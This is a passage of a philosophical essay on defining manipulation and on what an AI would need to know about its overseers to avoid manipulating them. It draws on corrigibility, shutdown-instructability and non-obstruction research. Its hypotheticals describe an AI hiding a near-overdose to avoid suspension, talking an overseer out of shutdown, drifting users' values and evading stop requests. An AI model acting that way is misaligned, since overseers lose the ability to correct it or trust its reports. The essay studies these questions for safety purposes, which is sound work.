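As Cohen reports, Noggle has argued that a nudge is manipulative if it makes an irrelevant fact more salient. A dish's height on the shelf has nothing to do with whether it is worth eating. Klenk replies that the manager's aim is to get the students to eat salad, and that any misdirection of their attention is a side effect. Cohen doubts that the students are doing anything wrong. People can't examine everything, so they have to rely on what they notice first, and in a short lunch break it can be sensible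 to take the first dish that is good enough.

If the target's ideals are the standard, the answer varies from student to student. The display moves a student who has been meaning to eat better closer to his own ideal, but it may move one who thinks lunch is for pleasure away from his, if it makes him want salad when he still thinks he should have chips.

It isn't clear that the manager is manipulating anybody. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative, and some defend the manager by pointing out that something has to go at eye level. The encyclopedia replies that a passenger on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but still mustn't deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. This shows that the manager has to justify his choice, but not that the choice is manipulative, so his case is only weak evidence against a definition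 of manipulation.

The table shows what would have to be true for each case to involve a departure from an ideal.

| Case | Influencer's reading | Target's reading | Objective reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional blackmail | Mark is bluffing, or expects Carola to act against her judgement | He is bluffing, or she acts against her judgement | He is bluffing, or she acts against her judgement |
| Peer pressure | The housemates expect Taylor to act against his judgement | He acts against his judgement | He acts against his judgement |
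| Justified anger | The politician thinks it distracts his opponents from something more important | The opponents think it does | It does |
| Sound arguments | The politician hides a motive she thinks is relevant | The voters would think it relevant | It is relevant |
| Food at eye level | The manager thinks it draws attention to the wrong things | The student thinks it does, or thinks he should eat something else | It does, or he wants the salad against his own judgement |
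| Camping trip | No departure | No departure | No departure |

### Adding the target's interests

Barnhill requires that the shortfall typically or probably work against the target's interests, which excludes some harmless influences. Suppose a friend tells a nervous speaker that her rehearsal went better than it did. He has given her a false belief, but he hasn't manipulated her on Barnhill's definition if a little too much confidence usually helps nervous speakers and is likely to help her. He has still acted manipulatively on Noggle's definition, because he lied.

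Adding a condition to a definition can only exclude cases, so it can't make the definition cover the camping trip, where nobody falls short of an ideal. Defining manipulation by harm to the target's interests instead of by ideals wouldn't work either. Someone who honestly appeals for donations asks people to give up money they could have spent on themselves, but that doesn't make the appeal manipulative.

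The condition also requires knowledge of the target's interests. Suppose the man who sells flood barriers frightens the woman by the river more than the danger warrants. Whether this is bad for her depends on whether she loses sleep, whether she can afford the barriers, and whether the fear might get her to move somewhere she would like better. The word "typically" makes the condition easier to apply, because groundless fear is usually bad for people. But to judge whether it is bad for this woman, he has to know something about her life. He may also think she would be better off in a flat on the hill, while she thinks nothing could make up for losing her house. So the condition again raises the question of whose opinion counts, this time about her interests.

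### Why another reading doesn't help

Klenk and Cohen both give up the ideal-deviation account. For Klenk, manipulators choose whatever method works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the target. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls this indifference rather than carelessness, because a manipulator may plan very carefully. Cohen replaces a strict definition with a cluster concept, so cases count as manipulation if they resemble clear examples closely enough, even if they don't all share a set of features.

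A defender of the account could instead limit it to trickery and treat pressure as a separate kind of manipulation. The encyclopedia points out that this leaves unclear why we call both manipulation.

All three readings agree in the camping case. The husband thinks his wife should now agree to go, she thinks so too, and they are both right. A rule that forbids only pushing people away from an ideal would therefore allow his manipulation under any of the three readings.

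## What would an AI have to know about its overseers to apply each reading?

A rule against pushing people away from an ideal would miss cases like the camping trip, but it would still forbid lies, red herrings and groundless reassurance. An AI system would have to work out what the ideal is before it could follow such a rule with its overseers.

Suppose an AI system orders the drugs for a hospital, and Ruth, the head pharmacist, has the authority to suspend it. Twice this week it ordered tablets of the wrong strength. She is wondering whether to suspend it and asks it for a report on the errors. The report will probably change how worried she is. To tell whether that change would be in the wrong direction, the system needs some idea of how worried she is now and how the report will affect her. It also needs an ideal level of worry to compare these with, and where it should look for that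 level depends on the reading.

| | What the system needs to know | Who could check it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer's reading | How worried it thinks Ruth should be | Someone who can find out what the system really thinks | Ruth may end up far too calm, but the system has not acted manipulatively |
| Target's reading | How worried Ruth thinks she should be | Ruth, unless the system has already changed her mind | The system pushes her away from her own ideal while trying to respect it |
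| Objective reading | How much worry the danger warrants, given what she has at stake | Other experts for the danger, Ruth for the stakes | The system moves her away from the right level, perhaps with great confidence |

### The system's own opinion

On the influencer's reading, the system can apply the rule without asking Ruth anything, because only its own opinions count, even if wrong. Noggle counts this in the reading's favour, because influencers can then always tell whether they are breaking the rule. This feature is less attractive when the influencer is a system that its overseers don't yet trust.

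Suppose training has left the system with bad values. It cares far more about keeping the shelves full than about patients, and it thinks everyone should. It truthfully tells Ruth that no ward ran short this week, which it considers the most relevant fact. It leaves out the patient who nearly took a double dose, because it doesn't think this matters much. Ruth stops worrying and leaves it running. On the influencer's reading, the system has advised her honestly, just as Noggle's sincere racist does when he spreads a fear he thinks is right. Noggle would presumably say again that the system has worse faults than manipulation. That is true, but Ruth needed the rule against manipulation to find out about those faults.

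On the influencer's reading, some systems with bad values would still count as manipulative. A system could want to stay switched on without thinking its overseers ought to want that, just as a burglar wants other people's silver without thinking they ought to want him to have it. If the system thinks the wrong orders give Ruth good reason to suspend it, and it talks her out of doing so, it is leading her astray by its own standards. This reading therefore covers a system that knowingly schemes against its overseers, but not one that sincerely believes they ought to keep it running.

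Schemers may come to believe that they are only helping, though. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, points out that people who learn how to change what others want mostly use that ability fully, and call it counsel, inspiration or charismatic leadership. He expects that an AI that wanted to follow social norms and avoid manipulating people, but also wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, would gradually shift people's norms in favour of paperclips while telling itself that it was giving helpful advice. On the influencer's reading, once the AI believed this, it would no longer be manipulating anyone.

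Byrnes bases this argument on how people behave, applies it to a future AI modelled on the human brain, and declines to comment on language models. Still, it is a good reason not to let any influencer be the only judge of whether its influence is counsel.

Somebody else would then have to find out what the system really thinks, which may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

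### Does the system have an opinion?

There may also be no settled opinion to find. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) gives the example of Alice, a social media user who has been spending her evenings at home. The algorithm that chooses what she sees shows her photos of her friends at parties and, when she has become dissatisfied with her life, an advertisement for concert tickets. She buys two. The algorithm's training rewarded it for clicks and for time spent on the site, and it has learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos.

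Accounts like Noggle's require a manipulative intention, and Graff has trouble finding anyone who has one. The company might, but philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions of their own, and companies control their public statements too carefully for these to be good evidence. Each employee can plausibly deny having intended the result, even if the company as a whole could have foreseen it. Whether an algorithm can have intentions is too controversial to base a case on. But we can't just drop the requirement. If Alice's friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert while she is in the same mood, she may decide just as badly, but he hasn't manipulated her, because he didn't know what mood she was in.

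If the hospital's system has no view about how worried Ruth should be, the influencer's reading gives us nothing to compare its report with, so the report doesn't count as manipulation. The amendment that covers the careless waiter doesn't obviously help, because it applies only to those who influence others intentionally. A system that can talk is harder to classify than Alice's feed, since Ruth can ask it how worried she ought to be. But suppose it would answer 3 out of 10 to one wording of the question and 7 to another. It isn't clear that either number is its opinion, and the same soothing report would be counsel if its opinion were 3 and manipulation if it were 7.

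According to Graff, Noggle can stay fairly neutral about which standards are correct because he can "outsource" the question to the influencer. Anyone who leaves the influencer's state of mind out of the definition has to say which influences are bad. Graff proposes that an influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. Graff treats this as a kind of negligence, like a housing company's failure to keep its buildings from collapsing. Autonomy, for Graff, requires among other things that people can act for good reasons and that their decisions fit their wider commitments. Applying the second condition to Alice seems to require knowing that she had been meaning to learn French. Graff replies that a feed that exploits its users' moods is likely to lead them away from their commitments, whatever those are.

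### Which billionaire?

On the target's reading, the system needs to know Ruth's own ideals. Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) uses the example of a valet to an ageing billionaire to show how hard this can be.

The billionaire is writing his will and wants to divide his money among his grandnephews. He asks the valet for the family photo albums to look through while he decides. He won't have time to see them all, so the valet could sway him by putting good or bad photos of one grandnephew on top. That would clearly be manipulative. It would be better to bring him a representative selection, and better still to ask what he wants to base his choice on and then select photos relevant to that.

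But suppose he says he cares only about whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, and the valet knows that he also values flattery. With gentle coaxing he would admit it, and the valet could then choose photos with both in mind. Should the valet coax him? If the coaxing fails, should the valet take flattery into account anyway? And what if he would admit it only under manipulation?

Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and partly knows it. He wants help deciding as he would have in his prime, but he won't admit how much his mind has declined, and his picture of himself in his prime is badly wrong. Armstrong asks whom the valet should keep in control: the billionaire as he is, as he was, or as he now imagines he was. A similar question comes up if he is lucid but has violent mood swings.

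Suppose there is a photo of one grandnephew giving a gushing speech at the billionaire's birthday party. The photo is a red herring by the standard the billionaire states, but relevant by the one he really uses. On the target's reading, whether the valet manipulates him by putting the photo on top therefore depends on which standard is his ideal. Asking him won't settle it, because he will just repeat the stated standard.

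In another variation, he wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could get him to focus on administrative costs, on animals, on his own community or on wherever the money would do most good, and Armstrong thinks all of these fit his undeveloped values. The valet can't find out his ideal of a good charity before teaching him, because the lessons will give him that ideal.

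### Judging influence by its outcome

Armstrong argues from these cases that an AI can't be fully corrigible without solving the problem of what people value. We can easily name techniques that a corrigible AI should avoid, such as tricking people, threatening them or abusing them emotionally, and an AI could probably learn to recognise them from examples. But if it could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation, avoiding those techniques wouldn't change what people ended up believing. Armstrong concludes that we have to judge influence by its outcome, comparing a person's current actions, beliefs and values with some idealised version of what they should be.

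An AI could make this comparison with incomplete knowledge. It could aim for a range of acceptable outcomes, or know that a man should value whatever is in a certain safe without knowing what the safe contains. Even so, Armstrong thinks the AI would have to do almost all the work of establishing human values. Once it had done that, it could simply pursue those values, so corrigibility would add little.

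That last step assumes that the AI has got the values right. Corrigibility is most useful when an AI is wrong about people's values and doesn't know it. Suppose the hospital's system has misunderstood what Ruth cares about. If it pursues what it thinks she wants, it will keep doing the wrong thing, but as long as it also refrains from steering her, she can notice the mistake and switch it off.

The argument also overlooks something we could judge besides technique and outcome, namely what the AI is trying to do.

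### Influence the user doesn't endorse

Armstrong was criticising an idea of corrigibility developed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano replied in the comments that, however pleasant the conversation was, he would say no if someone asked whether he wanted his AI to try to make him value something without his knowledge. On this view, the AI needs to know which kinds of influence he currently endorses, and it can ask him. It doesn't need to know what he ought to value.

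Christiano adds a test in which he asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it is trying to get him to believe something, he tells it that it has misunderstood what he wants, and it changes its behaviour. If it gives a false answer, he can ask related questions until he notices an inconsistency, unless it keeps up an elaborate set of consistent lies. He hopes there are no unclear cases between an AI that lies this way and one that is behaving corrigibly.

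This would make things much easier for Ruth. She could tell the system never to try to calm her down, and it could obey without knowing how calm she ought to be.

Armstrong thought this was better than other versions of corrigibility he had seen, but he doubted that it would help when an AI has to work out someone's preferences, as in the charity case. He also pointed out that true answers can mislead. If asked about its aims, a manipulative AI valet could truthfully reply that it was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Another commenter thought that motive could settle the charity case too. The AI would be allowed to steer the billionaire towards focusing on administrative costs because it had noticed that he was frugal, but not because this would make the charities easier for it to evaluate. Ideally, it would tell him what he might be convinced of and ask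 which way of convincing him he would endorse.

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, replied with a case in which the AI is completely honest. It tells its user that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, he should probably value something he doesn't value now, and the user accepts its offer to go through the arguments on both sides. But the AI gives some kinds of argument too much weight and others too little, and its efforts to make the arguments clear also make them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as he likes, get an honest answer to each, and still end up convinced of something false.

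Dai then asked whether the endorsement that counts is the user's at the start or the user's now. Christiano had called corrigibility a basin of attraction, meaning roughly that an AI which is nearly corrigible will accept the corrections that make it more so. If the user's original endorsement counts, he won't correct the AI after it has changed his mind, because he no longer sees anything to correct. If his current endorsement counts, corrections still make the AI more corrigible, but the AI can change what counts as corrigible by changing his mind.

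Christiano chose the current user's ideals. He accepted that the AI could change people's values, but wants it to do so only in the way they want. Dai answered that small errors about what people want could grow into a large drift in their values. Many people also have only a vague idea of how they would like their values to change, so the AI's own tendencies would largely decide how they do.

Suppose Ruth thinks 7 out of 10 is the right level of worry. Once a month she agrees to discuss safety with the system, and each discussion lowers the level she thinks is right by half a point. She endorses every discussion beforehand and is happy with it afterwards. After a year she thinks the right level is 1, which would have horrified her at the start. Karen gradually lost confidence in her memory in much the same way, but in Ruth's case nobody has to intend any harm.

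Christiano didn't deny that this could happen. He said that people can reach wrong answers to moral questions on their own, and that he wasn't hoping for an AI that removed the risk. He also thought it plausible that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and the decline of religion had done more than AI will to change people's values in ways they didn't endorse. Dai expected AI to change people's values more than any other communications technology, because most dealings between people would eventually pass through it. They agreed that corrigibility alone doesn't solve the problem of drift, but disagreed about how much priority the problem deserves.

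That may be good enough for corrigibility, which doesn't have to solve every problem at once. It is worse as a standard for manipulation, because if Ruth's current endorsement decides the question, nobody manipulated her at any point in the year.

### All the people she might become

Commenters on Byrnes's post had a similar argument in 2026. One suggested telling an AI to avoid anything its user would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. Another imagined that the AI also wanted a world full of pink ponies. It would look for a method of persuasion that the user wouldn't regard as manipulation at the time, but would call severe manipulation if he read about it in advance. The first commenter answered that someone who could be persuaded in this way must be fine with ponies, but the same reasoning implies that Karen must be fine with distrusting her memory.

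A third commenter, who wasn't very confident about the details, described a proposal from the Alignment Research Center. Before acting, the AI considers who the user would become after each action it could take, and it goes ahead only if these possible later selves, taken together, approve. Suppose the AI could show someone an advertisement so persuasive that she would want the world turned into paperclips. Most of her possible later selves never see the advertisement and would hate the result, so the AI doesn't show it to her.

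The same commenter gives a numerical example. Suppose the AI can give Ruth a series of experiences that change how much she cares about cats compared with dogs. The first moves her half a point in either direction, the second a quarter of a point, the third an eighth, and so on. By choosing the directions, the AI could move her anywhere within one point of where she started. But if every choice has equal weight, her possible later views are spread evenly around her present one, and most ways of combining them leave her view unchanged.

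But suppose a single experience would move her a whole point towards cats, and none would move her towards dogs. If the futures with and without it have equal weight, she should move half a point. With other weights, she should move more or less than that. Someone has to choose the weights, and they can't find out which are right by learning more about Ruth.

### Facts about the world and facts about Ruth

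On the objective reading, much of what the system needs to know has nothing to do with Ruth, such as whether the two wrong orders had the same cause and how often such errors reach a patient. It also has to know what she believes now, to tell whether its report brings her closer to the truth, but it can ignore what she cares about.

To apply the other ideals, the AI also needs to know what Ruth is deciding, what she thinks she has most reason to do and what she stands to lose. If she wants to know whether to suspend the system tonight, the difficulty of ordering by hand belongs in the report, but if she only wants to know what went wrong, it may be a distraction. A system that knew everything about drugs could avoid telling Ruth falsehoods without knowing anything about her, but it couldn't always tell whether it had frightened her too much.

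Even the part about the world is difficult here, because the most important fact is how safe the system is, and the system has to judge that itself. If it has a fault it can't detect, it will leave that fault out of its estimate of the danger and reassure Ruth sincerely but wrongly, as it could on the influencer's reading. But on the objective reading, other people can use the order records to show that it went wrong, without knowing what the system was thinking.

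This check gets weaker as systems come to know more than the people checking them. Byrnes thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover important truths and explain them to people. He wants an AI like a disagreeable nerd, who notices where people are confused and works out how to correct them. An AI with no interest in what its overseers end up believing would be safer in one way, but Byrnes doubts that it could explain anything new and unintuitive. The objective reading allows such a nerdy AI to push people towards the truth, but its overseers may be least able to check that it is doing so on the questions where they most need its help.

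### Is there a definition an AI could use?

Byrnes searched the proposals in the alignment literature for a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into an AI, and found none that reliably separates manipulation from counsel. Telling an AI to keep its impact small doesn't work, because good advice can change a person's goals as much as manipulation can. Another proposal identifies agents as things whose ends are easier to predict than the steps they take to reach them. An AI could respect people's agency in this sense and still brainwash them, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might pursue them through clever and surprising plans.

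Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no useful definition. On Byrnes's account, the everyday idea assumes that a person's choices normally begin with her and have no earlier causes. An AI that could predict people well would have little need for this assumption. It would increasingly see people as one more system that responds to pushes, much as someone balancing a pile of rocks sees the rocks.

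One commenter replied that deception, at least, needs no such assumption. One party says something false or incomplete, and the other predictably forms a wrong belief and acts on it in a way that serves the first. This seems right, because we can compare a belief with the truth and see whether it has become less accurate, whatever caused the change. But Byrnes is mainly worried about changes in what people want, and the three readings disagree about what those wants should be compared with.

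### If the AI had done nothing

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed a stopgap that uses none of the three readings. The AI in effect takes as the ideal the values its overseer would have if it did nothing. It compares these with the values she would have after it acts, and treats any difference as bad.

In Harms's scheme, the AI's score is the power it gives Ruth multiplied by the similarity between the two sets of values, where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. Suppose one report would give her 10 units of power, with a similarity of 0.9, and another would give her 14 units but change what she cares about, lowering the similarity to 0.5. The first scores 9 and the second 7, so the AI writes the first.

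Harms calls this a bad choice, in a passage Byrnes quotes, because it discourages the AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection, even by something "as benign as talking about the history of philosophy". He uses it because he doesn't know a better formal measure.

It can also stop the AI from protecting people. Suppose a salesman will charm Ruth into caring less about her patients unless the AI warns her. The warning would make her values differ from what they would have been without it, so the AI would lose points. Comparing her values over only the next few minutes, rather than her whole future, would reduce this problem, since the salesman probably needs longer than that to change them.

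Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms answered in the comments that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. So the AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plans, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes accepted that the objection may have been too strong, but still had no good idea how to give a brain-like AI a goal that relies on such an abstract distinction.

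Harms's answer handles the shop example, but it leaves a large gap for overseers. Ruth wants to suspend the system only because she thinks it endangers patients. If it convinces her that it is safe when it isn't, her terminal values are what they would have been otherwise, so the comparison shows no difference. Only the other half of the score, her power, could count against what the system did. The comparison also gives the same result for a person made kinder by true stories and one made crueller by propaganda, if their values have changed by the same amount.

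The stopgap, too, requires the AI to know its overseer. It has to predict what Ruth would value in a situation that never happens, and nobody can check that prediction directly. The hospital could estimate the reports' average effect on pharmacists' values by withholding them from some pharmacists and comparing the two groups after a year, but it still wouldn't know their effect on Ruth.

Byrnes also considers a standard based on what people would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, which is like Tarsney's standard without its modest limits. Counsel would move a person towards those conclusions, and manipulation would move her away from them. Byrnes asks whether such reflection has a definite result, whether a person would stay sane through it, and whether an AI that used this standard would still accept correction now. The last question is the most pressing for overseers,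 because an AI that was sure what Ruth would conclude after unlimited reflection would have a reason to disregard what she says now.

Harms's later work also requires the AI to have a picture of its overseer. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) sets out a research plan for AI models whose only goal is to empower the people they answer to. It still lists a formal measure of corrigibility, citing Harms's earlier work, as a possible reward in training. The approach is meant to avoid specifying human values in advance, but the model would have to maintain an understanding of the particular person it serves. Potham and Harms plan to compare several ways of storing this understanding, including a written description of the person's preferences and adjustments to the model's weights, and to test how accurate and how easy to update each one is. Ruth could read and correct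 a written description, but she couldn't do that with the weights.

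## How much of the standard can be stated without knowing the overseers' values?

Ruth's ordering system can avoid telling her falsehoods without any information about her. But a rule against pushing her away from an ideal also covers how sure she is, what she attends to, what she wants and how she feels. How much of that rule could a system follow using only facts about the world?

### Truth and confidence

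Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, expresses the ideal of truth as a formula. An AI assistant scores +1 for truthfulness if every sentence it utters follows from the actual state of the world together with what it has observed, and −1 otherwise. The score doesn't depend on anyone's values or on the assistant's own beliefs, so an honest mistake scores −1, as on the objective reading.

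To keep to this rule, a system has to choose its words carefully. "The two wrong orders involved different drugs" is true or false whatever Ruth wants, but whether "The system is safe enough" is true depends on how much risk she will accept. A true sentence can also leave someone with a false belief. If the system says that no ward ran short this week, Ruth may conclude that nothing went wrong. To foresee this, the system has to know how she reads reports, but not what she cares about.

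Confidence can also be checked without knowing the overseers' values. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and anyone with a record of her forecasts can check this. The strength of the evidence doesn't depend on Ruth's values either. If the system failed 1 out of 100 simulated orders last year and 3 out of 100 this year, the difference could easily be luck, but a rise from 100 to 300 failures out of 10,000 almost certainly isn't.

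But a calibrated system can still hide a great deal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 orders are for insulin and 21 of those fail, while only 9 of the other 900 do. A system that gives every order a 3 per cent chance of failing is calibrated, since 30 of the 1,000 fail, but Ruth won't learn that insulin orders fail 21 times as often as the rest. The system could also break the figures down by ward, supplier or hour of the day. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how finely to divide them, so the system has to decide which differences deserve her attention.

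### When relevance depends on values

Suppose the hospital tests the system every year, and its failure rate has risen from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. Ruth has to decide whether to deploy it for another year or go back to ordering by hand. Let *f* be the failure rate, *c* the cost of a failure and *b* the benefit of each use, compared with ordering by hand. She should deploy the system if

*f* × *c* < *b*.

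The loss from a failure must therefore be less than 1/*f* times the benefit of a use. This limit is 100 times the benefit at a failure rate of 1 per cent, and about 33 times at 3 per cent. So the rise changes her decision only if the loss is between about 33 and 100 times the benefit. The table shows the average value to her of each use for three sizes of loss.

| Cost of a failure (benefit of a use = 1) | Value per use at 1% | Value per use at 3% | Decision |
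|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Deploy at either rate |
| 60 | 0.4 | −0.8 | Deploy at 1%, but not at 3% |
| 500 | −4 | −14 | Don't deploy at either rate |

The system could truthfully report that 97 per cent of orders passed, or that failures have tripled. If Ruth puts the cost of a failure at 10, the pass rate gives her the right idea, and hearing that failures have tripled may frighten her out of using a worthwhile system. If she puts it at 60, she needs to hear that failures have tripled, and the pass rate may reassure her into a bad decision. If she puts it at 500, both statements distract her from the fact that the earlier failure rate of 1 per cent was already far too high.

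How bad a mistake is depends partly on facts. The hospital can find out how often nurses catch a wrong dose before a patient takes it, and what happens when they don't. But it can't look up how many hours of a pharmacist's time are worth one patient's bad reaction. Some people would reject any figure, because they think no amount of saved time could justify harming a patient.

The rise might also continue. If the rate tripled again, to 9 per cent, the limit would fall to about 11 times the benefit, so even someone who considers the fault 20 times as bad as the benefit is good has a reason to want to know about the trend. Whether the fault is getting worse is a factual question, and by investigating it, the system can make its report depend less, though still partly, on guesses about Ruth.

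### Desires and feelings

The system needs to know little about Ruth's values to respect the ideal for desires, even though this ideal might seem to depend on them more than any other. Her desires only have to fit her own beliefs about what she has most reason to do. The system could find out what those beliefs are by asking her one question, and it doesn't have to know how she reached them or whether they are right. If she thinks she should suspend the system tonight, it mustn't tempt her to put this off by offering to do the stocktaking she hates.

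The system could even do without the question if it tried to change what Ruth wants only by informing her. That would rule out all conditioning and temptation, including the kind that might help her do what she thinks she should. But it wouldn't prevent unintended side effects. If approving orders is easy and suspending the system is tedious, Ruth may become reluctant to do what she thinks is right.

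Whether an emotion is fitting depends on both facts and values. Facts about the world can be enough to show that an emotion doesn't fit, because the beliefs behind it should be true. If engineers have removed the fault that Ruth dreads, her dread no longer fits, whatever she cares about. Showing that an emotion does fit also requires knowing what the person wants. The system can safely assume that a pharmacist doesn't want to poison patients, so some worry about a real fault is fitting, but it can't work out from this how much worry is fitting.

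Emotions draw a person's attention to what is relevant, but Noggle notes in a footnote that they also help determine what is relevant to her, because what she cares about often depends on what she feels. If the system frightens Ruth about insulin errors, she may come to care more about them, and they may then deserve more space in its next report.

### Knowing roughly where the ideal is

The system can sometimes tell whether a report is a deviation with only a rough idea of how worried Ruth should be. Suppose it knows only that her ideal is from 5 to 8 on the scale from 0 to 10. If she is at 4, a report that moves her to 6 is never a deviation. She ends up just as far from an ideal of 5 as she was before, and closer to any higher ideal. But if she is already at 6, any move could be a deviation. Going up to 7 would take her further from an ideal of 5, and going down to 5 would take her further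 from an ideal of 8.

Moving someone up from *s* to *t* is safe only if the midpoint, (*s* + *t*)/2, is no higher than the lowest ideal she might have. So the system can move Ruth from 4 to 6 at most. Moving her down is safe only if the midpoint is no lower than the highest ideal she might have, so the system can move her from 10 to 6. Rough knowledge of someone's ideal therefore helps when she is clearly too calm or too frightened, but not when she is already within the range of ideals she might have. A little more knowledge can change this. If Ruth says her ideal is at least 7, the system can safely move her from 6 to 8.

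The system may not know exactly how worried she is now, either. If she could be anywhere from 3 to 5, raising her worry by even half a point could be a deviation, because she may already be at 5 and think 5 is right. A report that brought her to 5 from wherever she started would still be safe.

### Why silence is no escape

If Ruth is at 6 and any move could be wrong, silence might seem the system's safest choice. It leaves her where she is on the scale, so it never counts as a deviation. It also scores +1 on Nayebi's measure of truthfulness, since a silent assistant makes no false statements.

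But on Noggle's account, someone who intentionally leaves out a relevant fact acts manipulatively. The scale doesn't capture such omissions because it treats the ideal as fixed. Suppose that last year, when the failure rate was 1 per cent, Ruth's worry was at 4, which was the right level. Now the rate is 3 per cent, and the right level is 7. If the system doesn't mention the test, she stays at 4, unaware that this is 3 points too low.

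The system can't solve this by telling Ruth everything. A full record of 10,000 test orders would include the 300 failures, but they would be hard to find among the 9,700 orders that went through, and Noggle also counts flooding people with irrelevant information as manipulation. So the system has to choose what to tell her, and for that it needs some idea of what matters to her.

### Asking her, or showing her several answers

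The obvious remedy is to ask her. In the failure-rate example, she would only have to say whether she thinks the harm of a failure is less than 33 times the benefit of a use, more than 100 times, or somewhere in between. If the hospital asks her before the test, the system can't word the question to suit the result.

However, Ruth can answer only questions that somebody thinks to ask. If nobody asks whether she minds insulin errors more than other errors, her answers won't settle whether the system should report them separately. Her answers also leave out other people's concerns. A patient might rate a failure as ten times worse than she does, and a report based on her rating could omit what the patient would want her to consider.

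Instead of asking, the system could show her how the decision depends on her values. It could report that she should deploy it if the harm from a failure is less than 33 times the benefit, that she shouldn't if the harm is more than 100 times the benefit, and that in between, this year's rise is the reason not to. She wouldn't have to tell the system anything about herself, and a patients' representative could apply a different figure to the same report. Such a report would also suit the instructions that Potham and Harms drafted for training a corrigible model, which call for plainly visible actions that a person can understand if she takes time to think about them.

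This method works well when people disagree about one quantity. If they disagree about five, each with three possible ranges, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the system has to choose which ones to show. It could make itself look good by showing two lenient weightings next to one absurdly strict one. The method also doesn't control how the report makes Ruth feel, so she may read all the weightings and still come away too frightened or too calm.

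A second AI system could check what the first one left out. Armstrong's list of practical aids in *The limits of corrigibility* includes adversarial agents that reveal hidden drawbacks. He thinks that, at best, such aids can turn an AI's manipulation of people into a random walk instead of a process with a goal. That would still be a big improvement. Over a year, Ruth's monthly discussions with the system took 6 points off the level of worry she thought right. If each discussion had been equally likely to raise or lower that level by half a point, the level would typically have ended up less than 2 points from where it started.

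### Ruling out what a plausible overseer would reject

A system could also start from the range of values Ruth might plausibly have and avoid influence that is bad on *all* of them. A much stricter rule would avoid influence that is bad on *any* of them. If she is at 6 and her ideal is somewhere from 5 to 8, the first rule forbids only reports that take her below 4, while the stricter rule forbids moving her at all.

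The strict rule permits more if it applies to how things turn out for Ruth rather than to how worried she is. The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner proposed such a condition in 2020 and called it non-obstruction. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines it formally for the decision to shut an AI down. The definition uses a set of possible values a person might have and how she would behave under each. The AI is non-obstructive if, whichever of these values she has, she can expect to do at least as well with it as she would if it had shut down.

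Suppose Ruth might put the cost of a failure at either 20 or 60. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, each use of the system is worth 0.4 to her if the cost is 20 and −0.8 if it is 60, while ordering by hand is worth 0 either way. If the system persuades her to deploy it regardless of her values, it is obstructive, because she would be worse off if she put the cost at 60. If it gives her the figures and follows her decision, she either puts the cost at 20, deploys the system and gains 0.4, or puts it at 60, rejects the system and gets 0. The system doesn't have to find out which cost she assigns, as long as it lets her decision depend on it.

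This protects her without requiring anyone to know her values, but only from ending up worse off than she would be without the system. If she gains 0.4 from each use, the system could flatter her into spending 0.3 of it on extra computing power and still be non-obstructive. The protection also covers only the values in the set, so someone has to decide which values are plausible.

The condition can also forbid good advice. Suppose a warning would save Ruth from serious losses if she puts the cost at 60. If she puts the cost at 20, the warning would make her check so many orders that she would have done very slightly better by hand. The system must not give the warning, even though someone unsure of her own figure would probably want it.

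### Defining inappropriate influence

Carey and Everitt use the example of a future chatbot that has learned to keep people talking for as long as possible. It could steer the conversation so that a user never asks it to stop, or it could open a new chat window when she does. A definition of human control therefore has to cover the AI's influence on her request as well as its response. They call an AI *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

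- **Obedience:** if the person asks it to shut down, it always does.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that she asks for shutdown whenever, given the information she has, she can expect letting it continue to be worse for her than shutting it down.
- **Caution:** she can expect shutting it down to leave her no worse off than some neutral level, so it can't avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

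They prove that an AI which meets all three also leaves her no worse off than the neutral level, on average.

Vigilance, the condition that limits influence, deals with silence better than Nayebi's measure does. Suppose the system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 or 3 per cent, and Ruth values each use at 1 but subtracts 40 for each failure. A use is then worth 0.6 on average at the lower rate and −0.2 at the higher one. If the system reports the rate only when it is low, its silence is a sign that the rate is high, and a vigilant Ruth would suspend it. If she misses that sign and leaves the system running, it has failed to ensure vigilance.

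But if the system never reports the rate, she can't conclude anything from its silence. Each use is worth 0.2 on average, so she counts as vigilant even if she leaves the system running when the rate is 3 per cent. If it had always reported the rate, she could have suspended it whenever the rate was high, and her average gain would have been 0.3. So the condition catches selective silence but allows a system to keep her permanently uninformed.

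Carey and Everitt point out other gaps. The AI can still influence a person's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about things other than shutdown, if it does enough good to make up for this. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate her into being vigilant. Carey and Everitt accept these gaps partly because a definition based on behaviour is easier to test than one based on what the AI intends.

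They also prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's values and behaviour that preserves her vigilance. This supports Turner's view that non-obstruction is an underlying reason to want corrigible AI. But the result doesn't cover changes that make Ruth less attentive, which a manipulative system might try to cause.

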